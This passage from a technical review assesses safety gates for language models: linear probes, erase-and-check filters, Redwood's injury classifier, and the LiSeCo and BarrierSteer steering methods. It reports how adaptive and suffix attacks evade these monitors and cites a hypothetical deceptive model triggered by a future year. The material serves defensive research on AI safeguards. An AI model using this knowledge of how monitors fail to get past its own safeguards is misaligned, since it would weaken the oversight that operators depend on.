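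For some failures, the probability under today's data is uninformative. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

### A linear probe's margin

A linear probe comes with a worst-case proof that needs no data. If an activation h moves by a vector u, the score w·h + b changes by w·u, which is at most ‖w‖·‖u‖ in size. The gate's decision therefore can't flip while

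‖u‖ < |score − threshold| / ‖w‖.

With a score of 3, a threshold of 0 and ‖w‖ = 2, the activation can move less than 1.5 units in any direction without reaching the probe's boundary. The smallest steering edit calculated earlier for these numbers has the same length, 1.5 units, because both are the shortest distance to that boundary.

The certificate covers a ball of activations, so applying it to users' text requires knowing how far each permitted edit can move the activation. Changing one word changes an input vector, and later layers can amplify the difference. The formula doesn't limit this effect, so a one-word edit could move the activation by more than 1.5 units.

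Activation distance may also be only weakly related to how much a text has changed for a reader, because a rewording can preserve a request's meaning and still move the activation a long way. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) make a related objection to defences that assume small changes. An attack on an image classifier usually has to be hard for a person to notice, but a user trying to misuse a language model can add a conspicuous string of text longer than the request.

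The margin also doesn't show that the probe's decision was right. If a harmful request's activation is far on the benign side of the boundary, the margin is large, and the certificate guarantees that small changes to the activation won't correct the error.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues prove a guarantee about text itself. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. In its simplest form, the method checks the prompt, then removes d tokens from the end, one at a time, checking again after each removal. If the filter labels any version harmful, the method labels the original prompt harmful.

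If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter recognises the original, the method detects the attack whatever the suffix contains. The detection rate with any such suffix is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on the plain requests.

To calculate the certified rate, Kumar and colleagues only had to test the filter on prompts without suffixes. A filter based on Llama 2, an open language model, detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a smaller language model they trained for the task, detected all 120 in its test set. When erasing up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 and DistilBERT filters correctly labelled about 97% and 98% of safe prompts, respectively.

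This guarantee is worst-case over suffixes but average-case over requests. The 92% applies to harmful requests like those in the test set, and the proof does not cover the 8% that the filter misses even without an attack.

The set is also narrow, because it contains only texts that keep the original request intact and add tokens to it. Paraphrases and translations are outside it. Kumar and colleagues extend the method to a block of tokens inserted anywhere and to separate tokens scattered through the prompt, but these extensions require many more checks. For a 20-token prompt and up to six erased tokens, the method must check 7 versions for suffixes, 106 for a single inserted block and 60,460 for scattered tokens. In their tests with scattered tokens, DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds per prompt with up to two erased tokens and 28.11 seconds with up to six.

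A probe could provide the same suffix guarantee as erase-and-check with only one pass through the model. Most language models compute the activation at each position from that token and the ones before it, so later text doesn't change it. If a probe fires on the last token of a harmful request, it will still fire there after someone adds a suffix, as long as the suffix doesn't change how the request splits into tokens. A gate therefore has the guarantee if it fires when any of the last d + 1 tokens of the user's text scores above the threshold. As with any gate that checks several tokens, the operator has to calibrate the threshold on the highest score. The guarantee doesn't cover text placed before the request, because that text can change every activation after it.

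### The 2022 Redwood study

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to make a classifier highly reliable by attacking it and training on its failures. The classifier, a separate language model rather than a probe, screens the output of a system that continues short stories and must never add an injury to a character. The system rejects any proposed sentence that the classifier scores above roughly 0.2%. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted, and a language model paraphrased some of them. The team added these examples to the training data over three rounds.

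In a sample of 100,033 ordinary passages, the final classifier missed two of the 2,447 that were injurious, or 0.08%. By a standard calculation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 0.26%. It also rejected 24.5% of harmless passages, but this barely reduced the quality of the finished stories because the system could propose another sentence.

The original classifier, which had no adversarial training, also missed two. The two classifiers had the same number of misses on ordinary test data, but the final one was harder to attack. With a rewriting tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes.

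Redwood later judged the project more harshly, concluding in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it hadn't produced an adversarially robust classifier. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher found a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass. The team also suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks. The team doesn't take the project as proof that the approach fails, since poor training choices could explain the result.

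### What adaptive tests establish

In an adaptive test, the tester chooses inputs with the defence in mind. One success disproves a claim about every input in a set. The exploding-eyes sentence, for example, disproves any claim that Redwood's classifier catches all injuries. If the tester finds no failure, the result shows only that the tester didn't find one with the tools and time available. Attacks can evade even a monitor with perfect results on ordinary tests. An automated attack reduced the detection rate of Kumar and colleagues' DistilBERT filter, used without erasing, from 100% to zero.

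Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster method that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with suffixes from the same automated attack, but a different attack might evade it more often. Full erase-and-check has a guarantee that covers every suffix up to the length limit, whatever attack produces it.

The time needed to find a failure is informative, but it depends on the tester as well as the defence. Ziegler and colleagues found worse failures than their contractors did, partly because they used different search strategies.

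An adaptive test can support a statistical bound if the tester fixes a randomised attack procedure in advance. If 3,000 independent runs of the procedure all fail, its success rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the procedure defines a single distribution of inputs, so this bound is the weakest kind of guarantee and doesn't cover a better attack.

### How much should an operator demand?

The argument for a worst-case guarantee is strongest when one failure could be catastrophic. Ziegler and colleagues use the term "high-stakes reliability" for the aim of avoiding even a single catastrophic failure during deployment. A low average miss rate doesn't achieve this if the system handles enough requests, or if someone is searching for inputs it misses.

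Ziegler and colleagues accept that preventing every catastrophic failure may be impossible with current techniques, so they measure failure rates on adversarial examples and the effort needed to find new ones. A guarantee is also difficult because harm is hard to define. Erase-and-check avoids defining harm by taking the filter's classification of the original request as given, so its proof covers only what happens when someone adds tokens.

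The other reply is that many uses don't need such a guarantee. Kuhn and colleagues note that robust optimization can be too conservative in practice because it treats every value in the uncertainty set alike and considers only the worst. Kumar and colleagues say that many applications may be better served by a faster method without a certificate. If a gate corrects a chatbot's tone, for example, an occasional miss does little harm, and the extra computing time and false alarms that come with a worst-case guarantee could outweigh its benefits.

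A worst-case guarantee mainly has to cover harmful prompts that the gate fails to flag, since ordinary users don't word their requests to fool it. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues certify only the detection of harmful prompts and measure how often their method mislabels safe ones.

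## What do steering methods with proofs actually prove?

Some steering methods come with a theorem that covers every input, including inputs chosen to defeat the gate. This worst-case guarantee applies only to where an activation lies after the edit. Whether the resulting text is acceptable depends on the probe and on everything the model computes afterwards.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) distinguish steering from control in *LiSeCo*. They use "steering" for pushing activations towards a desired outcome without guaranteeing it, and "control" for keeping activations inside a region defined by numerical limits. Their method, Linear Semantic Control, provides control in this sense, but only over activations.

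### How LiSeCo computes an edit

LiSeCo starts from a function that scores text, such as a neural classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Cheng and Amo Alonso used such a classifier to score 30,000 online comments. They ran the comments through the language model and trained one linear probe per layer to predict the score from the last token's activation. They trained the probes on the scores rather than on yes-or-no labels so that each probe's output could serve as a toxicity rating.

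The operator then chooses an allowed range, such as 0 to 0.1. For each new token, LiSeCo computes the probe's score at every controlled layer. If the score is outside the range, LiSeCo adds the smallest vector θ that brings it back to the nearest limit. For a probe with a sigmoid output and an upper limit p, the edit is

θ = ((ln(p/(1 − p)) − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

when the sigmoid of w·h exceeds p, and zero otherwise. This is the smallest-edit rule for a linear probe from the first section, with ln(p/(1 − p)), the value of w·h at which the sigmoid equals p, as its target. It divides by ‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖ because it multiplies w itself, which has length ‖w‖.

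Suppose that ‖w‖ = 2, w·h = 3 and p = 0.1. The probe's output for this activation is 0.95, so LiSeCo intervenes. The target for w·h is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, and the edit is ((−2.20 − 3)/4)w, or about −1.30w. This moves the activation 2.60 units and brings the probe's output to exactly 0.1.

Cheng and Amo Alonso also solve the reverse problem, in which the operator limits the length of the edit and lowers the score as far as possible within that limit. The solution is a step of fixed length along w, as in ordinary steering. In the example, a step of length 1 lowers w·h from 3 to 1 and the rating from 0.95 to 0.73. This version guarantees a small edit but puts no limit on the score.

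An edit at one layer changes what all later layers compute, so finding the smallest total edit requires solving for the edits at all layers together. Cheng and Amo Alonso consider this too much computation to do during generation, so they solve for each layer's edit separately. The total edit may therefore be larger than necessary, but the score is still in the allowed range at every controlled layer.

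### A guarantee about the probe's own score

The theorem holds for every vector of the right length. It doesn't require a calibration set or assume exchangeability, and a user can't break it by rewording a request. However, the score it bounds comes from the same probe that determined the edit, so the theorem would also hold for a probe with random weights.

Now suppose the model is partway through an insult in slang that was missing from the training comments, and that w·h = −3. The probe's score is 0.047, below the limit of 0.1, so LiSeCo makes no edit and the model finishes the insult. The theorem still holds because the score stayed within the allowed range throughout. This is a miss in the sense used earlier, and the theorem does not limit the number of misses.

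Cheng and Amo Alonso checked the activation-space result on three models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B) and three tasks (reducing toxicity, reducing negative sentiment and switching from English to Spanish). They set narrow target ranges at values from around 0.01 to around 0.99, and the probes' scores after the edit fell within them. This confirms that the implementation follows the formula, but it is not evidence about the generated text.

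Theorems of this kind are also easy to obtain. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that LoReFT, a method that learns edits to a prompt's activations, makes the smallest edit that meets a particular linear condition. Their theorem describes the geometry of the edit and doesn't establish whether the condition has anything to do with safety.

### What would extend the guarantee to text

Cheng and Amo Alonso state a sufficient condition in their Lemma C.1. Let f be the probe at some layer, let R be the rest of the model after that layer, and let a be the function that scores text. If

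f(h) = a(R(h)) for every h in activation space,

then keeping the probe's score in the allowed range also keeps the text's score there. The proof is short, since the condition makes the two scores the same function.

For toxicity, a weighted sum and a sigmoid would have to reproduce exactly the combined effect of all the remaining layers and a separate neural classifier, even at activations that no text produces. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice. The lemma also treats the remaining layers as if they returned a finished text, but one pass through the model gives probabilities for a single token, and toxicity is a property of a whole passage.

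A weaker condition would be enough for safety. Every activation the edited model can reach inside the allowed region would have to lead to acceptable text, but the probe could be wrong about activations outside that region. A finite test set can't establish even this weaker condition for every input. In the middle layers, the probes' validation accuracy was about 90% for toxicity, above 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language.

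Validation accuracy is also measured on unedited activations. LiSeCo moves an activation exactly to the boundary of the allowed region, a point the model might never have produced by itself, so a rating of 0.1 may not mean the same thing there as it does for an ordinary comment.

The layers after the edit might also partly undo it. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) note that language models keep producing coherent text when someone perturbs their activations. They find regions, which they call basins, along the directions used for steering. Adjusting the steering strength to move activations from one basin to another made words in the target language significantly more likely than steering at a fixed strength did. If a probe's boundary and the edge of a basin are in different places, the smallest edit that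 satisfies the probe could be too small to change the text. Their result doesn't directly test this conjecture about LiSeCo.

### LiSeCo's results on familiar data

For toxicity and sentiment, Cheng and Amo Alonso took ten-word prompts from the datasets they had used to train the probes. The unsteered model continued half of these prompts in a toxic or negative way. There were 160 to 186 toxicity prompts per model and 500 sentiment prompts. LiSeCo controlled the layers from the eighth onwards.

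Lowering the allowed score steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative continuations in all three models. LiSeCo was competitive with the other steering methods tested, and its text was about as natural as the unsteered model's, measured by how well another language model predicted it. On prompts that the model would have continued harmlessly without steering, LiSeCo barely changed toxicity, sentiment or naturalness.

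However, the scores of the text did not match the scores in the activations. Even at the most extreme settings, some continuations remained toxic or negative, and toxicity responded over a narrower range than sentiment. For these two tasks, the same classifier labelled the training data and judged the results, so the test can't reveal errors in the classifier.

The language task shows the gap more directly, because anyone can tell which language a text is in. Gemma continued an English prompt about flights with about a dozen English words before switching to Spanish mid-sentence. LiSeCo had kept the controlled layers within the probes' allowed range from the first of those English words.

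The choice of layers mattered even more. When Cheng and Amo Alonso controlled only the last layer, the average probability a language classifier gave to the output being Spanish was between 0.40 and 0.45 in the three models. Controlling only the middle layer gave 0.78 for Llama, 0.46 for Gemma and 0.57 for Mistral. Controlling every layer from the eighth onwards gave 0.99, 0.92 and 0.99. The theorem holds for the controlled layers in all of these settings, so it can't explain why some work and others don't.

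### The English-to-Spanish shift test

Cheng and Amo Alonso then tested the same probes and settings on three kinds of English input that were not in the training data, with 100 inputs of each kind. The table gives the average probability that the output was Spanish.

| Input | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same source as the probe data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
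| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral maintained their performance on poems and parliamentary text and got slightly worse on code. Gemma got worse on all three kinds of text, and its standard errors of 0.03 to 0.05 are too small to explain the larger drops.

Gemma often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. The probes were trained only to separate English from Spanish, so a Portuguese continuation could plausibly satisfy the constraint even though the task had failed.

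Cheng and Amo Alonso write that LiSeCo's theoretical guarantees hold in-distribution. The theorem itself applies to any activations, including those from code, but the link between the probe's score and the text depends on the distribution. In their list of limitations, they warn that "the intervention is only as good as the probes" and that the probes are only as good as their training data. They also found LiSeCo less effective when the prompt already had the unwanted property, and they recommend it more for prevention than for correction.

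### Control barrier functions

LiSeCo's allowed region has flat boundaries because its probes are linear. SaP (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) combines several linear constraints into a region with many flat sides. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports testing a version with 30 sides in a space of 16,384 learned features. When an activation falls outside the region, SaP searches for a nearby replacement by gradient descent, typically in 100 small steps. The search penalises violations but doesn't forbid them, so the replacement may still be outside the region.

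Tran and colleagues' own method, BarrierSteer, allows curved boundaries and replaces the search with a formula. It uses control barrier functions, which engineers developed to keep robots and other moving systems within safe limits. A barrier function B is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller must choose movements for which

rate of change of B ≥ −αB,

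where α is again a steering strength.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, B is its distance from the wall in metres, and α = 0.5 per second. At 10 metres, the car may approach at up to 5 metres per second, and at 2 metres, at up to 1 metre per second. It slows down as it gets closer and never reaches the wall. If B is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so the system has to move back towards safety. Engineers call a region forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside.

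BarrierSteer has to learn its barrier from examples and assume a simple law of motion, whereas engineers working on a car know where the wall is and how the brakes work. Tran and colleagues trained four small neural networks per model on activations from layer 20, using responses that a classifier had labelled safe or unsafe. They gave every token the label of its whole response, so the opening words of an unsafe response count as unsafe even if they are harmless. Responses to 320 harmful requests, under nine kinds of attack, yielded about 2.75 million labelled activations per model, but the data are less varied than that number suggests.

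The "motion" is the step from the previous token's activation to the current one. If all the barriers are zero or above at the current activation, BarrierSteer changes nothing. Otherwise, it replaces the actual step with the closest one that satisfies the barrier condition, still starting from the previous activation.

With a single linear barrier and α = 0.1, suppose the barrier's value was 1 at the previous token and is −3 at the current one. The condition requires the value to rise by at least 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from the previous token, so the edit brings the current value to 1.3, inside the safe region. If the previous value was −5 instead, the value has already risen by 2, which is more than 0.3, so the formula leaves the activation at −3, outside the safe region.

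### The invariance theorem and its assumptions

BarrierSteer merges its barriers b₁, …, b_K into one smooth function,

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(exp(−κb₁(h)) + … + exp(−κb_K(h))),

where κ controls how closely B follows the lowest barrier. B is never higher than the lowest barrier, so if B is at least zero, so is every individual barrier.

Tran and colleagues prove that the edited step satisfies the barrier condition for B. Under their assumptions, an activation inside the merged region stays inside, and a violation outside it shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its size over one unit of time, a reduction of about 10% at α = 0.1. They state explicitly that the theorem doesn't guarantee that one edit reaches the safe region.

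The first assumption is that the barriers are smooth, which holds by design. The second is that the step between two consecutive tokens approximates the model's behaviour well near the current activation. Tran and colleagues defend this as a local approximation that has worked for diffusion models, which generate output through many small refinements. But consecutive tokens can have very different activations, and BarrierSteer takes one full step where the proof assumes continuous motion. The example that stayed at −3 illustrates this difference, since the edit didn't reduce the current violation.

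The theorem also takes the learned barriers as given. If they misclassify an activation, the guarantee covers the wrong region. BarrierSteer's guarantee is therefore weaker than LiSeCo's even in activation space, because LiSeCo's edit always brings the score into the allowed range.

### BarrierSteer under attack

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four models with 80 harmful requests held out of training. The static tests used the same nine attack methods as the training data. The adaptive test used a tenth method, which optimises against the defended model and was not used in training. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. For BarrierSteer, the figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs.

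| Model | Static: no defence | Static: SaP | Static: BarrierSteer | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: SaP | Adaptive: BarrierSteer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 ± 23.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 ± 1.9 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 ± 2.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 ± 2.2 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 ± 1.8 |

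On the static tests, BarrierSteer nearly eliminated successful attacks in all four models. It was also much faster than SaP. Generating one set of answers with Qwen took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

The adaptive results vary far more. On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped every static attack in all five runs, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time. The attack succeeded 70% of the time without the defense, but the standard deviation over the five runs was 23 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. On Llama, BarrierSteer cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 72% to 1.6%. The same theorem applies to both models, so the difference must come from something it doesn't cover, such as how well the learned barriers match harmful text.

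A good result on Llama doesn't require a theorem either. A reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.0%, but the model refused 68% of harmless prompts, compared with 43% for BarrierSteer.

### The cost of stronger steering

The steering strength α matters a great deal, and the paper reports its value inconsistently. The text gives 0.01 for the main results, but the results for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match the rows for 0.1 in the paper's comparison of strengths, and only Qwen's match 0.01. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than with no defence.

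The next table gives results, in per cent, at three of the seven strengths. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a set of safe requests used to test for excessive refusals. GSM8K is a test of school-level maths word problems.

| Model | α | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.01 | 73.0 | 35.0 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| | 0.1 | 53.0 | 32.0 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
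| | 1.0 | 67.0 | 34.2 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.01 | 61.3 | 15.5 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| | 0.1 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| | 1.0 | 7.3 | 57.9 | 43.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.01 | 18.7 | 43.6 | 46.5 | 21.4 |
| | 0.1 | 1.6 | 43.4 | 46.6 | 20.9 |
| | 1.0 | 3.3 | 49.1 | 44.4 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.01 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| | 1.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

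Stronger steering protects Ministral and Qwen better but makes them much less useful. When α doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 on Ministral, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21% to 68% and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63% to 10%, while the adaptive attack's success rate fell only from 20% to 11%. On Gemma, stronger steering reduced accuracy without reliably stopping more attacks, and the 53% attack success rate in the main results is the lowest among the seven strengths.

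Tran and colleagues say BarrierSteer preserves performance on ordinary tasks. This is mostly true at moderate strengths, but Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 24.9% without a defence to about 13% even at the weakest setting. Scores were similar with SaP and simple activation addition, so the drop may be due to something the steering experiments had in common rather than BarrierSteer itself.

### Merging fourteen barriers

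B can combine any number of barriers, so an operator can train one for each type of harm and merge them. Tran and colleagues did this for 14 categories on Qwen. Without a defence, the model gave harmful responses to 22.8% of the test prompts. The rate averaged 4.7% with a single barrier and fell to 0.86% with all 14 merged.

A barrier trained only on copyright violations reduced harmful responses across all 14 categories to 5.7%. This is useful in practice, but it suggests that the barrier responds to something much broader than copyright. So a proof that an activation satisfies the "copyright constraint" isn't specifically about copyright.

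The theorem also explains less of the merged result than it might seem. Tran and colleagues tried enforcing the barrier condition separately for each of the 14 barriers, with the smallest possible change. This left 1.8% of responses harmful, about twice as many as the merged version. They explain that a low κ takes more of the constraints into account. But a low κ also lowers B itself. With κ = 0.01, the value used here, B is about −264 when all 14 barriers are exactly zero, so any correction has to be much larger than the individual barriers require. At κ = 50, where B closely follows the lowest barrier, 7.6% of responses were harmful.

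The published results for this test cover only harmful responses, so they don't show how many harmless prompts the model refused. In a separate test on Gemma, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced MMLU accuracy from 71% to 44%.

### What an activation-space guarantee is worth

Tran and colleagues write that their guarantees "apply to latent representations rather than providing strict worst-case guarantees for generated text". They say a worst-case guarantee for text isn't realistic because a barrier learned from finite data can't certify every possible response, and because later layers can turn an apparently safe activation into unsafe text.

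LiSeCo's theorem is still useful for engineering because it rules out one cause of failure, an edit too weak to bring the probe's score to its target. CAST adds its refusal vector at a fixed strength, so the same edit can be too weak for one prompt and needlessly strong for another. LiSeCo also leaves an activation unchanged when its score is already acceptable, which helps explain why the generated text stays natural.

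Tran and colleagues provide some evidence that calculating the edit matters. They used BarrierSteer's learned barriers to gate two fixed edits on Gemma. Static attacks succeeded 18.2% and 12.5% of the time with these edits, compared with 19.5% without a defence and 0.0% with BarrierSteer's own edit. The comparison probably favours BarrierSteer somewhat, because the first fixed edit ran at a single default strength.

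The theorem also makes failures easier to diagnose. If LiSeCo has brought a score into range and the text is still toxic, the fault must lie in the probe or in what the model does after the edit, not in the edit's size relative to the probe. Cheng and Amo Alonso suggest using this gap between activations and text to test whether a concept that a probe can detect also influences what the model writes.

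An operator who needs a guarantee about text has to test the text. One way is to calibrate LiSeCo's limit p. The operator runs the complete system on held-out prompts at several values of p, judges the responses, and applies *Learn then Test* to find the values that keep the rate of toxic responses below a chosen threshold. The resulting bound is in-distribution and depends on the judge's definition of toxicity. The same procedure works for a steering method that has no theorem. Conformal risk control is less suitable for calibrating p because lowering p could make an individual response worse.

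## If the gate fires correctly, does the intervention work?

The gate only determines which requests trigger the intervention. Even when it fires correctly, the user can get a harmful or useless answer if the steering is too weak, pushes in the wrong direction or ruins the text. Bounds on the gate's error rates, whether in-distribution or worst-case, therefore don't limit how often the gate and steering together fail.

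### The end-to-end failure rate

Let π be the share of target cases, t the gate's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. Two more numbers describe the action. When the gate fires, e is the chance that the action succeeds on a target case, and d is the chance that it harms a benign one. Assume that without the mechanism, the model fails on every target case and on no benign case. With the mechanism, the share of all requests that end badly is

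π[(1 − t) + t(1 − e)] + (1 − π)fd.

The square brackets contain the misses and the correct firings whose action fails. The last term covers the benign requests that the mechanism spoils.

Suppose that out of 100,000 requests, 1,000 are target cases (π = 1%). The gate misses 100 of them (t = 0.9), and the action fails on 180 of the 900 it catches (e = 0.8). The gate also fires on 990 benign requests (f = 1%), and the action harms 99 of those (d = 0.1). The total is 379 failures, or 0.38% of requests, compared with 1% without the mechanism. If t falls to 0.2 because users start wording their requests differently, there are 800 misses, 40 failed actions and 99 harmed benign requests, for a total of 939, or 0.94%.

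| Mechanism | t | f | e | d | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | – | – | 1.00% |
| Steering, good gate | 0.9 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.38% |
| Steering, gate that misses most targets | 0.2 | 1% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.94% |
| Steering, perfect gate | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | – | 0.20% |
| Weak steering, good gate | 0.9 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01% |
| Blocking, good gate | 0.9 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1.09% |

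With weak steering, the mechanism does slightly more harm than good, even though the gate is as accurate as in the first steering example. The mechanism reduces failures only if πte exceeds (1 − π)fd, which is harder to meet when target cases are rare. At π = 0.1%, the first steering example would raise the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.13%.

Blocking always stops the harmful answer, but it also spoils every benign request on which the gate fires. The formula treats a harmful answer and a spoiled benign one as equally bad. An operator who disagrees can multiply the last term by a relative weight. With the numbers in the table, blocking is better than steering if a spoiled benign answer is less than about a fifth as bad as a harmful one.

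### Steering medical answers

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether steering can correct wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering medical exam questions. Liu focused on "overthinking", meaning that the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten samples but gets it wrong in others after long reasoning. A linear probe distinguished correct responses from overthinking errors with up to 81.5% accuracy.

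On the full test set of 1,273 questions, none of 29 ungated steering settings reliably improved accuracy. In three settings that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of answers but did not correct more answers than it made wrong.

Liu then tried gating on 300 questions. At each generated token, a probe estimated the probability that the answer would be correct, and the system steered only when this estimate was low.

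| Steering | Accuracy | Change in points | Errors corrected | Correct answers damaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60.0% | – | – | – |
| Always on | 52.0% | −8.0 | 39 | 63 |
| Gated, estimate below 0.5 | 57.0% | −3.0 | 37 | 46 |
| Gated, estimate below 0.3 | 61.3% | +1.3 | 35 | 31 |
| Gated, scaled strength | 62.7% | +2.7 | 45 | 37 |
| Gated below 0.5, along the probe's weights | 60.3% | +0.3 | 38 | 37 |

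Constant steering significantly reduced accuracy. The best gated versions removed this damage, but none was significantly better than no steering. With only 300 questions, a modest gain is still possible. A 95% interval around the best result runs from roughly −3 to +9 points.

The gate was also barely selective. The probe gave 93% of tokens a probability below 0.5, and even with the threshold at 0.3, the system steered 61% of tokens. Liu had trained the probe on the last token of finished responses, but the gate applied it to every token, and this mismatch in token position is itself a kind of distribution shift.

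A more accurate gate might not have helped much. Across questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002, so the cases the probe identified most confidently were no easier to correct than the rest.

### Why predicting is not controlling

A direction can predict a property well and still be poor for steering. For example, an activation might have only two coordinates. The first is on average 1 unit higher in texts with the property than in texts without it, and the second has the same average in both classes. Within each class, both coordinates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

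The first coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. A probe that also subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate reaches 0.95, because the subtraction cancels much of the variation the two coordinates share. The second coordinate helps even though it carries no information about the property by itself. But a steering edit of length 1 along the probe's weights, (1, −0.9), raises the first coordinate by only 0.74 and lowers the second by 0.67. Almost half of the edit's squared length comes from changing a coordinate whose average doesn't differ between the classes.

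If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class averages. The usual steering vector is Δμ itself. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a series of directions between these two for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

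In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for detection. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. But for truthfulness, a direction near the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as Δμ. For sentiment it steered 76% to 100% as strongly, but only 22% to 54% when Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the same prompts they steered.

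These results raise concerns about methods such as LiSeCo, which edits activations along the probe's weights. CAST avoids this problem by using separate vectors for the gate and the refusal.

A better direction may not be enough if the model also uses that direction for something else. Liu found that 88% of the overthinking vector's squared length lay along a component shared with other kinds of error. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions on a 300-question subset raised it by 0.3 points on average. The error signal may overlap with the computation needed to answer, or the direction may itself be part of correct reasoning. Liu's data can't distinguish these explanations, but in both cases pushing along the direction disrupts computation that the model needs to answer correctly.

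Timing is another obstacle, because most of the signal that a question will lead to overthinking appears while the model is already writing its answer. At the end of the prompt, a probe recognised these questions with a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

The failure may be specific to fixed linear edits. Liu also trained a small neural network to compute a different edit for each activation. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points on the full test set, correcting 140 answers and damaging 104.

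### How much of the benefit does a gate keep?

Sadeghi and Becker also tested gated steering on 4,000 factual questions, using a vector that pushes the model towards "I don't know". To sort the model's errors, they sampled five more answers to each question. They call an error confident if at least four of the extra answers repeated the original, and uncertain if at most two did and all six answers were wrong.

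The gate reads the last token of the prompt and fires if the probe's score is above the 90th percentile for questions that the model answers correctly. The benefit is the rise in abstentions on uncertain errors, and the harm is the rise in abstentions on questions the model had answered correctly. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that a successful gate must keep at least 80% of the benefit and at most half of the harm.

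They also tested a gate that replaces the probe with the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first answer token. This entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In the table, "weaker" means constant steering, with its strength set so that it has the same cost as the probe gate. Benefits and costs are in percentage points.

| Model | Steering | Benefit | Cost | Benefit kept | Cost still paid |
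|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Always on | 44.4 | 7.5 | – | – |
| | Probe gate | 28.9 | 2.5 | 65% | 33% |
| | Entropy gate | 40.0 | 3.4 | 90% | 46% |
| | Always on, weaker | 24.9 | 2.5 | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Always on | 30.1 | 3.0 | – | – |
| | Probe gate | 25.2 | 0.8 | 84% | 29% |
| | Entropy gate | 22.8 | 1.3 | 76% | 43% |
| | Always on, weaker | 12.2 | 0.8 | 41% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Always on | 18.3 | 0.8 | – | – |
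| | Probe gate | 17.4 | 0.6 | 95% | 80% |
| | Entropy gate | 18.0 | 0.6 | 98% | 80% |
| | Always on, weaker | 15.0 | 0.6 | 82% | 80% |

The probe gate passed only on Qwen, and the entropy gate only on Llama. Gemma's result means little, because the model lost five correct answers out of 644 under constant steering and four with either gate.

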